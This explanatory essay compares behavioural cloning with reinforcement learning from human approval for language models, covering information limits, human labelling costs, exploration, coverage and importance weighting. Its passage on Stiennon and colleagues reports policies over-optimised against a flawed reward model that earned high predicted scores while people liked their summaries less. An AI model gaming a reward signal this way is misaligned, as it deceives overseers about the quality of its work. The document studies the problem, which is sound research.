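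The difference in information per token grows with the length of the answer. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that learning to predict text provides about 3 bits per token for most of training. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass or fail, and one working on a long software task might write a million. For the software task, the maximum information per token is around a million times lower than for text prediction.

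*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, tested one consequence of this argument. LoRA is a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. If reinforcement learning provides very little information, even a very small set should be able to store it. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, sampling 32 answers to each. At 1 bit per answer, this is about 320,000 bits, while the smallest version of LoRA adds 3 million parameters. Training only those parameters worked as well as training the whole model. But in supervised training, small versions fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

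The 1-bit figure follows from the form of the REINFORCE update, in which the overseer's rating affects only the weight on the gradient. An update therefore cannot contain more information about the overseer's preferences than that weight does.

The experiment is consistent with the argument but doesn't test it closely. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the smallest addition could hold 6 million bits, almost 19 times the estimate, so it could have succeeded even if each answer had provided several bits. Schulman and colleagues also noted that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that trained the model to predict its environment could learn much more from each episode.

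The limit also depends on the form of the feedback. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post whose author asked readers to report mistakes, points out that rating every token would let the information grow with the length of the answer. Partial marks also raise the limit, although Oxford AIGI doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finely graded score.

A more basic objection is that some bits are more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps. Its explanation is that a reward bit is entirely about success at the task, while most of the information in text is about incidental wording. Learning to predict that wording adds gradients that are effectively noise for the task.

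A variation on the 100-choice example supports this explanation. Suppose only the first choice affects the rating, and the demonstrator makes the other 99 by tossing a coin. A demonstration now provides 100 bits, but only one is about the task. The program needs 9,900 demonstrations to reach the 10% standard, the same as the number of samples it needs with pass-or-fail ratings and a baseline of 0.5. Demonstrations lose their advantage because the demonstrator is no longer consistent in 99 of the 100 choices.

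The essay's other argument is less convincing. It rests on the observation that models learn less from supervised training on their own successful answers than from reinforcement learning, although supervised training has a target at every token. But the model wrote those answers, so the only new information is which ones passed. As *sft v rl* notes, selecting successes this way still provides only a constant amount of information per answer. A simpler explanation for the difference is that this supervised training discards the failures. Ahmadian and colleagues gave the same reason for expecting leave-one-out to beat a method that trains only on the best of several samples, and in their experiments it did.

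Both sides accept that a few bits of information are enough only for a small change to a model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch, and that it works when earlier training has brought the model close to the desired behaviour. Oxford AIGI suggests that the shortage of information may limit how broadly a model learns more than its skill at the tasks it trains on. The bit counts are upper limits, and a model may absorb far less from a demonstration than the demonstration contains.

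### The cost in human hours

When people provide the signal, the practical measure is how much a model improves per hour of their work. Wu and colleagues measured this in the first stage of a project on summarising novels, where a model summarises short passages. They had the same trained workers write demonstrations and compare summaries, because earlier comparisons of the two training methods had used reference summaries of uneven quality scraped from the internet.

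They cloned three versions of a 6-billion-parameter model, from about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. For the two smaller sets, they then asked workers which of two summaries sampled from the cloned model was better, and collected about as many comparisons as there had been demonstrations. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and ran one round of reinforcement learning.

Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes and writing a summary another 4, so a demonstration cost 6.5 minutes. A comparison took 1.5 minutes after reading, and workers usually made three for each passage, which spread the reading time. Wu and colleagues estimated 2.3 minutes per comparison and measured 1.8. Using the measured time, the human cost of each training set works out as follows:

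| Training data | Human hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 | About equal to the next row |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 692 | About equal to the previous row |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,167 | Worse than the next row |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,383 | Significantly better than the previous row |

At the smaller scale, comparisons replaced an equal number of demonstrations without hurting performance. At the larger scale, each comparison was worth more than a demonstration, and the mixed set still took 36% fewer hours. Each comparison provided less than 1 bit of information, while a demonstration could provide thousands. Bit counts are therefore a poor guide to what an hour of human work will achieve.

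The pattern fits the two-action example. A weak model learns from early demonstrations how to write a summary at all. Once it can, each further demonstration mostly reflects one person's choice among many acceptable summaries, while a comparison is between two summaries the model produces. But every comparison-trained model had first been trained on demonstrations, so the experiment does not show that comparisons could replace the first 5,000 demonstrations. It also covered only one task, one model size and one round of reinforcement learning.

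In mathematics and programming, people no longer need to rate each answer, because a program can check the final answer or run the code. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, was trained this way on 5.3 million rated answers. At 1.8 minutes each, people would have needed about 159,000 hours to rate them, or some 80 years of full-time work. Automatic checking made it practical to overcome noise by sampling 16 or 32 answers per question, and the main costs became computing power and writing problems with checkable answers. A machine can also provide targets for imitation. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model supplies a target for each word of the trained model's own answers. There is still no automatic checker for summaries of novels, so the hours people spend reading and judging remain a large part of the cost.

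## Finding good actions that the model rarely tries

More samples or a better baseline will reduce the noise in a training signal, but neither helps when every sampled answer is bad. Suppose the overseer would rate one answer in a million at 1 and all the others at 0, and the program samples 10,000 answers. In 99% of such batches every rating is 0, so the REINFORCE gradient estimate is 0 and the model doesn't change. The ratings are identical, so the signal looks free of noise, but its true variance is very high because of rare successes that the program hasn't sampled.

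A task is a *hard exploration* problem if the model almost never samples an action good enough to earn a reward. Punishing failures doesn't solve it. With a fixed baseline of 0.5, each failure gets a weight of −0.5 and becomes less probable, but this doesn't show the model which answer is good. Even a search that never repeated a failed answer would need about 500,000 tries on average.

### A lock with 20 choices

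A lock that opens after 20 correct choices between left and right has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so a model that chooses at random opens it about once in a million tries. Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, uses a similar example, a binary tree that an agent descends by going left or right. The choices represent a robot's movements or the words of a language model. Swamy separates exploration (experiencing the right outcomes) from specification (knowing whether an outcome was good). The lock poses only the exploration problem, since anyone can see whether it has opened.

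One correct demonstration shows the right choice at all 20 steps. Behavioural cloning can then raise the probability of each choice, even if the model would rarely have produced the whole sequence.

Ratings can be nearly as good if the overseer gives one after every choice. A model that guesses needs two tries on average to get the first choice approved. It can then keep that choice and move on to the second, so the whole lock takes about 40 tries. The table shows what happens when the overseer rates less often, assuming the model keeps approved choices and guesses at random between ratings.

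| When the overseer rates | Stretches to get right | Average tries per stretch | Total tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every choice | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| After every 5 choices | 4 | 32 | 128 |
| After every 10 choices | 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| After all 20 choices | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

Partial marks at the end would also work. If the overseer reports how many of the 20 choices were right, the model can change one choice at a time and check the score, which takes at most 21 attempts. So the difficulty depends on how detailed the overseer's approval is.

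Fine approval, with a rating after each step, is not enough when a single step has very many possible answers. Suppose each of the 20 steps offers 50,000 options, about as many as some language models have tokens. A model that guesses at random needs about 50,000 tries per step, or a million in all. In general, if the model picks the right option with probability q at each of H steps, it needs about H/q tries with step-by-step ratings and about 1/q^H with a single rating at the end.

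*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves results of this kind for policy gradients, under an assumption about how clearly the right answer stands out. If the overseer rates only finished answers, the number of ratings needed depends on how much probability the starting model already gives to the right answer. For a model pre-trained by the usual gradient method, improving on the error rate from pre-training can take exponentially many ratings. If the overseer rates every token, the number needed grows only in proportion to the answer's length and, in the worst case, to the number of options per token.

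The same difficulty can arise within a single action. If the overseer approves one paragraph at a time and each paragraph depends on 20 two-way choices, a model that guesses has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting each paragraph right.

### Groups in which every answer fails

In GRPO, the weight on each answer is its reward minus the average reward for the group of answers to that question, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of 8 is correct, its weight is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If all 8 fail, every reward equals the average, so all the weights are 0. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a "zero-advantage group" (an answer's *advantage* is how much better it is than the policy's average). They point out that such groups come mainly from the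 hardest questions, where the model most needs to learn something new.

At a success rate of 1%, a group of 8 has a 92% chance (0.99⁸) of containing no correct answer. The table lists this probability for other success rates and group sizes.

| Success rate | All 8 fail | All 32 fail | All 256 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 77% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% | 8% |
| 10% | 43% | 3% | Almost never |

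Larger groups are more likely to contain at least one correct answer, but they don't reduce the average number of answers the model must generate for each correct one. At a 1% success rate, 256 answers contain 2.6 correct ones on average, whether the program treats them as one group or as 32 groups of 8.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) concludes that a model learns a new action after training on enough groups in which that action succeeded. The required number can be calculated before training, and it held across learning rates, optimisers, variants of GRPO and model sizes. Suppose a run needed 20 such groups. With 8 answers per group, an action that succeeds in 1% of answers would take about 260 groups in total, and one that succeeds in 0.01% would take about 25,000. Developers could use a calculation like this to tell in advance which tasks are beyond their budget.

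### How coverage limits the search

Everything so far depends on how much probability the starting model already gives to good answers, which researchers call its *coverage*. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) compares the starting model with the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Its coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which that policy raises the probability of any answer. This is roughly the number of answers the starting model must produce before a good one turns up by chance. If the starting model guesses at the 20-choice lock and the policy always opens it, the coefficient is 1,048,576.

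A heavy penalty makes the coefficient smaller because the best policy under that penalty succeeds less often. With a reward of 1 for an open lock and β = 0.1, the coefficient is about 22,000, but the best policy opens the lock only 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, the best policy opens it 99.8% of the time, and the coefficient is back to about a million.

Foster and colleagues separately count the ratings an algorithm requests and the answers it samples from the model, using the number of samples as a stand-in for computing time. They describe each answer by a list of d numbers, called features, and study a simplified policy that adjusts the starting model's probabilities according to a weighted sum of these features. This resembles a language model in which training changes only the last layer. They also assume that the best policy has this form.

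In this setting an algorithm can manage with few ratings even when coverage is poor, because what it learns about one answer carries over to others with similar features. But for the hardest problems of this kind, any algorithm that rates only a small fraction of the possible answers must still draw about as many samples as the coverage coefficient, up to a limit set by the KL penalty and the number of features. The proof uses a problem with one good answer that the starting model rarely gives. To find it, an algorithm must either keep sampling until the answer appears or search blindly through the policy's possible settings, which takes exponentially long when there are many features.

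Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit, called SpannerSampling:

1. It samples many pairs of answers from the starting model, and asks for ratings only when a pair differs in a new way from the pairs it has already rated.
2. It fits a model of the reward to these ratings.
3. It samples from the starting model again, favours answers with a high predicted reward, and ignores the predictions where it has too little data. It has the chosen answers rated, refits the reward model and repeats.

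Poor coverage makes the first step slower, but the number of ratings stays about the same. By contrast, Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm that explores only by sampling from policies of the simplified form cannot keep both the number of ratings and the computing time low. The proof relies on a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. Changing the training objective to encourage novelty is therefore not enough in their setting, and the algorithm also has to sort through the starting model's samples.

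Coverage can be much better when measured word by word than over a whole answer. In the lock, the best policy only doubles the probability of each correct choice, from 0.5 to 1, but over 20 choices these factors multiply to 2²⁰. Foster and colleagues describe another algorithm that receives ratings only for finished answers, yet the computation it needs depends on the word-by-word coefficient. It must be able to restart from partial answers, and the features of a partial answer must indicate how promising it is. A lock that gives no sign of progress until the last choice has no such features, so this algorithm wouldn't open it any faster.

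The lower bound concerns a worst case with a single question. Real training runs use thousands of questions that share one set of parameters, and a method learned on an easy question may raise the success rate on a hard one. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, but it does rule out an algorithm that finds rare answers efficiently for every starting model.

### Where coverage comes from

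Most of a language model's coverage comes from pre-training, which is a loose form of imitation. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask when this kind of training gives a model enough coverage for what comes after. For a number N, they calculate how often an answer drawn from the training data is at least N times more probable in the data than in the model. A result of 5% at N = 100 means that the model gives 5% of the answers drawn from the data at most a hundredth of their probability in the data.

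They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for *Best-of-N* to succeed. This method samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary".

The usual measures of pre-training can miss the difference. Consider two models that learn from an overseer who always gives the same correct answer to each question:

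- Model A copies the overseer perfectly on 95% of questions, and on the other 5% gives the correct answer once in 1,000 tries.
- Model B gives the correct answer about 71% of the time on every question.

A and B both have a KL divergence of about 0.35 from the overseer, so they look equally good by that measure. But with 100 samples per question, B almost always finds the correct answer, while A fails on about 4.5% of all questions. B would also be easier to improve with reinforcement learning, because groups in which every answer fails would be very rare.

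In their main theorem, Chen and colleagues prove that learning to predict text also improves coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the average prediction error. Errors add up over a long text, so the total error can be large even when coverage is good, meaning that the model rarely gives a good answer far too little probability. The theorem assumes that some setting of the model matches the training data exactly. It also applies only to answers in the data, so to use it for a later task, Chen and colleagues assume that the data include good answers to that task reasonably often.

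In the paper's experiment on a graph reasoning task, KL divergence kept falling during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not always the best for sampling many answers, and a selection method based on coverage found better ones. For a developer who plans to follow imitation with reinforcement learning, the best point to stop imitation may not be where prediction error is lowest.

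### Whether reinforcement learning can go beyond the starting model

If approval can only make answers that the model already samples more likely, reinforcement learning might make the model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 measures how much the model can solve when given many tries.

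*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The trained models did better with one sample per problem (pass@1), but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9% ahead with 128 samples per problem. On the AIME 2024 competition, the trained model solved almost no problem that the starting model couldn't also solve with enough samples.

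In one training run with 8 answers per problem, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Sampling 32 answers instead of 8 helped slightly, but the starting model still had higher pass@k at large k. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

Accuracy can rise while pass@256 falls if training improves the model on problems it already solves fairly often but makes it worse on those it rarely solves. Suppose the starting model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 15.5% to 45%. But the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 tries falls from 92% to 23%, so average pass@256 drops from 96% to 61%. Training keeps reinforcing successes on the first problem, but most groups of attempts at the second contain no successes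 to reinforce.

With many samples, a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. They looked at 25 hard problems that the starting model had answered correctly in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. For the trained model, they found one for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the result on those problems. Their evidence that the starting model was already likely to produce the trained model's reasoning is weaker, because that comparison used only two AIME problems.

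*What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved in 64 attempts fell by about three.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a language model can solve. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can achieve this. Both findings could be right, since Yue and colleagues left open whether scaling up the training could eventually take a model beyond what it could solve at the start.

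Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. They compared plain reinforcement learning with a method that first gives the model a few worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or not solve at all. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied GRPO. The table shows pass@256 averaged over the three benchmarks.

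| Starting model | Before training | Plain reinforcement learning | With teacher solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

On average, plain reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points, and the method with teacher solutions raised it by 9.8. Plain reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow what a model can solve, since it lowered the LLaMA model's score by 15 points but raised Qwen3-8B's by 14. One AIME problem changes a row by about 1.1 points, so the smallest differences mean little. The gains were larger and more consistent when a teacher supplied solutions that the model couldn't find. This fits the theory that reinforcement learning can strengthen a rare solution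 but needs some way to get the first few examples of it.

*KARL* (2026) reports evidence for new abilities in agents, which take many actions before they finish a task. After three rounds of training, the model's best result in two attempts was better than the starting model's best in 16. This comparison alone can't show that the model learned beyond what the starting model knew, which is how *KARL* presents the result. A starting model that solves every problem 5% of the time solves 56% of them in 16 attempts. If training raises the rate to 40%, the new model solves 64% in two attempts, even though the starting model could already solve every problem occasionally. Yue and colleagues usually saw the starting model overtake the trained one when both had many more attempts.

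Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every possible text a tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. So "beyond the starting model" has to mean beyond what that model finds in a realistic number of tries. A solution that appears once in 1,000 tries is of little use to someone who asks once and can't check the answer.

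Making existing skills more reliable can also let a model complete tasks that it almost never completed before. Suppose a task has 10 steps and the starting model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in 1,000 tries, and has only a 22% chance of completing it at least once in 256 tries. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the whole task about 60% of the time. This effect may explain why results for agents look more favourable than results for single mathematics problems, although none of these experiments tested that explanation directly.

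### When a demonstration can replace the search

Saunders argues that good human data let a model skip exploration. This is true of actual demonstrations, but less true of his own imitation update, because it finds its targets by sampling. On a lock that gives no credit for a partly correct sequence, his update would have to search through the same million sequences as REINFORCE.

Yue and colleagues found support for the advantage of real demonstrations when they compared a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained by reinforcement learning with one trained to copy long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The copying model scored well above the starting model at every value of k. They concluded that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, which they had not seen reinforcement learning do. Other developers had already released these models, so they differed in the amount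 and kind of training as well as the objective.

Imperfect demonstrations can still help with exploration. Suppose a demonstrator gets each choice in the lock right 90% of the time, and the model learns to do the same. The model then opens the lock in 12% of its tries, and about 65% of groups of 8 tries contain at least one success for reinforcement learning to reinforce. A demonstrator who knows only the first 10 choices also helps, because finding the remaining 10 takes about 1,000 tries instead of the million needed for all 20.

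But if no one knows any part of the combination, no one can demonstrate it. The same is true of a mathematical problem that no person or model has solved, even if a program could check a proof immediately. A stronger teacher can help a weaker model, but the strongest model has to be trained without one. Iterated amplification is meant to solve this problem, but it works only if the overseer can split the search into parts and tell whether each part is correct. If the only feedback on a 20-choice lock is whether it opens at the end, extra assistants can try more combinations at once, but together they still have to try about a million.

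## Giving weight to the actions that matter most

On the 20-choice lock, every choice matters equally, because one wrong choice keeps it shut. In most tasks, some choices matter more than others. In the pineapple answer, whether the model writes "about" or "roughly" before a figure doesn't affect the result. But if it writes that a pineapple spends two months in storage instead of two weeks, the estimate rises from 230,000 to a million.

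Behavioural cloning treats "roughly" and "months" alike. The loss on each word depends on how improbable the demonstrator's word was under the model, not on what a different word would have led to. An overseer who rates the finished answer would ignore "roughly" but lower the rating for "months". This difference is one of the main arguments for training by approval.

The difference matters most when a model can't learn everything. Suppose a small model can learn only one of two improvements to a 100-word answer. It can gain 0.05 nats of log-probability on each of 99 stylistic words, or 2 nats on the decisive word, "weeks". A nat is the unit of log-probability for natural logarithms, so a gain of 0.05 nats multiplies a word's probability by about 1.05, and a gain of 2 nats multiplies it by about 7.4.

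| Improvement | Total gain in log-probability | Chance of writing "weeks" |
|---|---|---|
| 99 stylistic words | 4.95 nats | 0.10, as before |
| The decisive word | 2 nats | 0.74 |

The stylistic improvement reduces the cloning loss more than the improvement on the decisive word does, so a model trained by cloning would end up with better style and still give the wrong answer 90% of the time. If the overseer rates correct answers 1 and all others 0, improving on the decisive word raises the average rating from 0.10 to 0.74, while improving the style doesn't change it.

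Even making "weeks" certain would gain only 2.3 nats, less than half the gain from the style. The mismatch grows as the model improves. Raising the probability from 0.74 to 0.99 would cut the error rate from 26% to 1% but gain only 0.29 nats, about as much as six stylistic words.

Cloning does put a lot of weight on a decisive word that the model almost never writes. If "weeks" started at a probability of 0.001, raising it to 0.74 would gain 6.6 nats, more than the gain from improving the style. The example also assumes that the two improvements compete. A larger model, or the same model with more training, might make both improvements, in which case the weighting would affect only the order in which it learned them.

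### Important and trivial errors in summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used this argument to explain why they trained on human preferences. They wrote that maximum likelihood, the cloning objective, does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. Christiano worked on the project, which OpenAI ran with models similar to GPT-3.

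The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The researchers first cloned summaries that users had written for their own posts. They then paid people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on about 65,000 comparisons, and used PPO to maximise the reward model's score minus a KL penalty. Each summary received one score for the whole text, and its words were not scored separately.

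People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those from a clone ten times larger 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from length, because the preference-trained models wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. After adjusting for length, people still preferred the preference-trained model's summaries to the users' own about 65% of the time.

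Two of the project's smaller tests bear more directly on important errors. In one, the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, which changes the meaning a great deal but the wording very little. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. The other tested whether log-probability under the cloned model, the quantity that cloning maximises, could predict which of two summaries people would prefer. When both summaries came from preference-trained models, it matched their preferences no more than 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward model matched them 62% of the time. Using a larger clone did not reliably help.

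The headline comparison is weaker evidence for the argument. People rated the preference-trained summaries higher on accuracy, coherence and coverage, but the improvement was largest for coverage, or how much of the important information a summary included. If the main benefit had been fewer invented facts, accuracy should have improved most. The clones had also learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues said they could not afford to collect as many high-quality demonstrations, so differences in data quality may explain part of the gap. Wu and colleagues later had the same workers supply both demonstrations and comparisons, and once the model had learned the basics, comparisons still improved it more per hour of the workers' time.

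The reward model also gave some features the wrong weight. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, whereas human judges preferred it 76% of the time. To see the effects of such errors, the researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Summaries improved at first, but with further optimisation people liked them less and less, even though the predicted scores were high. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

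### Critical states

Researchers in robotics and games use the term *critical state* for a situation in which the choice of action strongly affects the outcome. A robot arm can approach a cup along many paths, but it has to close its fingers in the right place. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) asked whether rewards are more useful than demonstrations when a task has only a few critical states.

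*Offline reinforcement learning* learns from a fixed record of actions and rewards without trying anything new. Cloning can use the same record but ignores the rewards. A state is non-critical if it has a large set of good actions, each of which loses at most ε/H of future reward compared with the best action, while every other action loses a larger amount Δ. Here ε is a small number and H is roughly the number of steps in the task. For example, many directions are good enough in a wide tunnel, but every state on a path along a cliff edge is critical.

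Their theorem says that offline reinforcement learning can do at least as well as cloning in the worst case, up to constant factors, even on nearly perfect demonstrations. It requires several conditions:

- A trajectory contains about one critical state on average, whatever policy the agent follows.
- The total reward for a trajectory is at most 1, as when the agent either succeeds or fails once.
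- The record visits states as often as the best policy would, and includes every action in every state a minimum number of times.
- Non-critical states have enough good actions, and the bad actions are bad enough to stand out.

In the proof, reinforcement learning and cloning do equally well in the critical states, and reinforcement learning's whole advantage comes from the other states. If the demonstrator occasionally steers towards the tunnel wall, a clone learns to do so occasionally too. Reinforcement learning can use the rewards to rule out the wall and settle on any of the good directions. As the size of the record, N, grows, reinforcement learning's chance of choosing a bad action falls exponentially, while the clone's falls only in proportion to 1/N.

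In the decisive-word example, the model has limited capacity, and cloning uses it on the wrong words. The theorem has no capacity limit, since the policy can store a separate choice for every state. It supports a different argument, that a method with access to rewards doesn't have to reproduce the demonstrator's habits in states where many actions would work.

Kumar and colleagues prove that when the demonstrations are perfect and come from exactly the situations the agent will face, no offline method can in general improve on cloning by more than logarithmic factors. In their experiments on small grids, cloning did best on this kind of data, however many states were critical, from one to all of them. Reinforcement learning did much better when the agent started from different positions than the demonstrator had.

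Larger experiments used an algorithm called CQL, which estimates the future reward of each action and deliberately underestimates it for actions that rarely appear in the data. The table shows success rates on three simulated robot tasks. The noisy data came from a scripted expert that made mistakes, and all the datasets were the same size.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
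|---|---|---|---|---|
| open-grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| close-open-grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Tuning made a large difference. Across all 11 comparisons on expert data, which also included mazes and a simulated hand, untuned CQL beat cloning once and lost nine times, while tuned CQL won eight and lost two. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL without any extra trials in the environment, and they gave cloning an advantage by reporting its best checkpoint. A developer who switches from cloning to offline reinforcement learning without tuning may well get a worse policy.

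The biggest gains came from noisy data, which show what happens after a mistake. These gains don't test the theory about critical states, because the number of critical states stayed the same. Only the small-grid experiments varied that number.

Later work has not settled the comparison. Kumar and colleagues argue that, as tasks get longer, cloning's worst-case error grows faster than the error of reinforcement learning on suitable noisy data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) re-examines how task length affects cloning, and whether the known weaknesses of learning from recorded demonstrations are fundamental or better algorithms and analysis could remove them. *Offline reinforcement learning for job-shop scheduling problems* (2024) found that adding a reward term to cloning improved schedules for jobs on shared machines, though a larger weight on that term was not always better.

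### Weighting demonstrations by importance

Hubinger, who favoured imitative amplification, replied that imitation does not have to treat all data equally. Designers could collect more demonstrations where they matter most by using *active learning*, in which the training program chooses which examples to ask the overseer about. They could also weight the imitation loss on each example by the example's importance. He claimed that perfect imitation would still minimise the weighted loss.

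Whether he was right depends on what determines the weights. Suppose the weight w(s) depends only on the situation s. Cloning then maximises

Σ d(s) w(s) [ Σ o(a|s) log p(a|s) ]

where d(s) is how often situation s occurs in the demonstrations, o(a|s) is the probability that the overseer takes action a there, and p(a|s) is the model's probability. The expression in square brackets is largest when the model matches the overseer. Multiplying it by a positive number makes it larger or smaller but doesn't move the maximum, so the optimum is still a perfect imitator.

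The weights change the result when the model can't match the overseer everywhere. In the decisive-word example, a weight of 3 on "weeks" makes its improvement worth 6 nats, more than the 4.95 for style. Any weight above about 2.5 would be enough to outweigh style. For a language model, the situation is the question plus the answer so far, so designers have to choose the weight for each position before seeing the word the overseer wrote there.

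If the weight depends on the action, the optimum moves to

p(a) = o(a) w(a) / Σ o(b) w(b)

where the sum runs over all the actions b. Consider an overseer who estimates pineapples from consumption 60% of the time and from import statistics 40% of the time, and who would rate these answers 0.7 and 0.8. The average rating is 0.74, so the advantages are −0.04 and +0.06. One common choice of weight is exp(advantage/β), where a smaller β makes the weights more unequal.

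| Weight on each demonstration | Consumption at the optimum | Import statistics at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| 10 for every answer to this question | 60% | 40% |
| exp(advantage/0.1) | 36% | 64% |
| exp(advantage/0.02) | 1% | 99% |

Advantage weights change the model's objective from imitating the overseer to getting approval. At the optimum, the model learns the same policy as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, starting from a perfect clone of the overseer. As β approaches 0, the model always gives the highest-rated answer. The update still looks like cloning, but Hubinger's safety argument for imitation no longer applies.

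Advantage weights are also a limited substitute for reinforcement learning, because they can only shift probability among actions the demonstrator took. On seven Atari games with noisy data, Kumar and colleagues found that a clone improved once with such weights did significantly worse than CQL, even though they had tuned the clone, but not CQL, with live trials. Repeating the improvement many times helps when the demonstrator rarely takes the best actions, but doing so amounts to full reinforcement learning.

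Selecting data can change the optimum in the same way, because discarding a demonstration gives it a weight of 0. *Identifying Expert Behavior in Offline Training Datasets Improves Behavioral Cloning* (2023) describes a classifier that picks out expert-like behaviour from mixed robot data. A policy cloned from the selected data imitates the experts rather than everyone who contributed. This is useful if the experts are the intended target, but it is still a change of target. Discarding whole situations is also a problem, because the loss then has no effect on what the model does in them.

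Active imitation also needs a way to recognise the situations that matter. Spencer and colleagues let a learner drive a car while a human expert watches, and the expert takes over only when the driving is not "good enough". This avoids asking the expert about every stretch of empty road. Their algorithm converts the record of interventions into constraints on the learner's estimates of how good each action is, instead of simply copying the corrections. A period without an intervention therefore works rather like an approving rating.

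The main difficulty with Hubinger's reply is finding the importance weights. How much a situation matters depends on how much better some actions are than others, so the weights depend on ratings. The proposal can still work, because designers can use ratings only to set the weights and take the actions to imitate from demonstrations. For example, an overseer could rate several possible next words at each position. If stylistic alternatives all get the same rating, those positions keep a weight of 1. If "weeks" gets 0.8 and "months" gets 0.2, that position could get a weight of 1 plus ten times the difference, or 7. The decisive word would then be worth 14 nats, and the optimum would still be a perfect imitator. But the overseer would have to supply ratings as well as demonstrations, and very unequal weights would let a few examples dominate each batch.

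### Importance in an approval signal

Training by approval gives more weight to important actions only to the extent that the ratings do. In Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, the difference between two summaries' scores is the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. If 95% of people would reject one summary because it gives the wrong name, and 95% would reject another because it is clumsy, each scores 2.9 points below the summary people prefer to it. The score reflects how reliably people notice a fault, which may have little to do with how much harm the fault causes.

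Training by approval can also give too little weight to situations that are rare but dangerous. Suppose one question in 10,000 asks about a drug dose, and a mistake could kill someone. If ratings run from 0 to 1, raising the model's success rate on that question from 50% to 100% adds 0.00005 to the average rating. Raising the rating of every other answer by 0.01 adds 200 times as much. A batch of 5,000 randomly chosen questions has only a 39% chance of including the drug question, so the overseer may never rate an answer to it.

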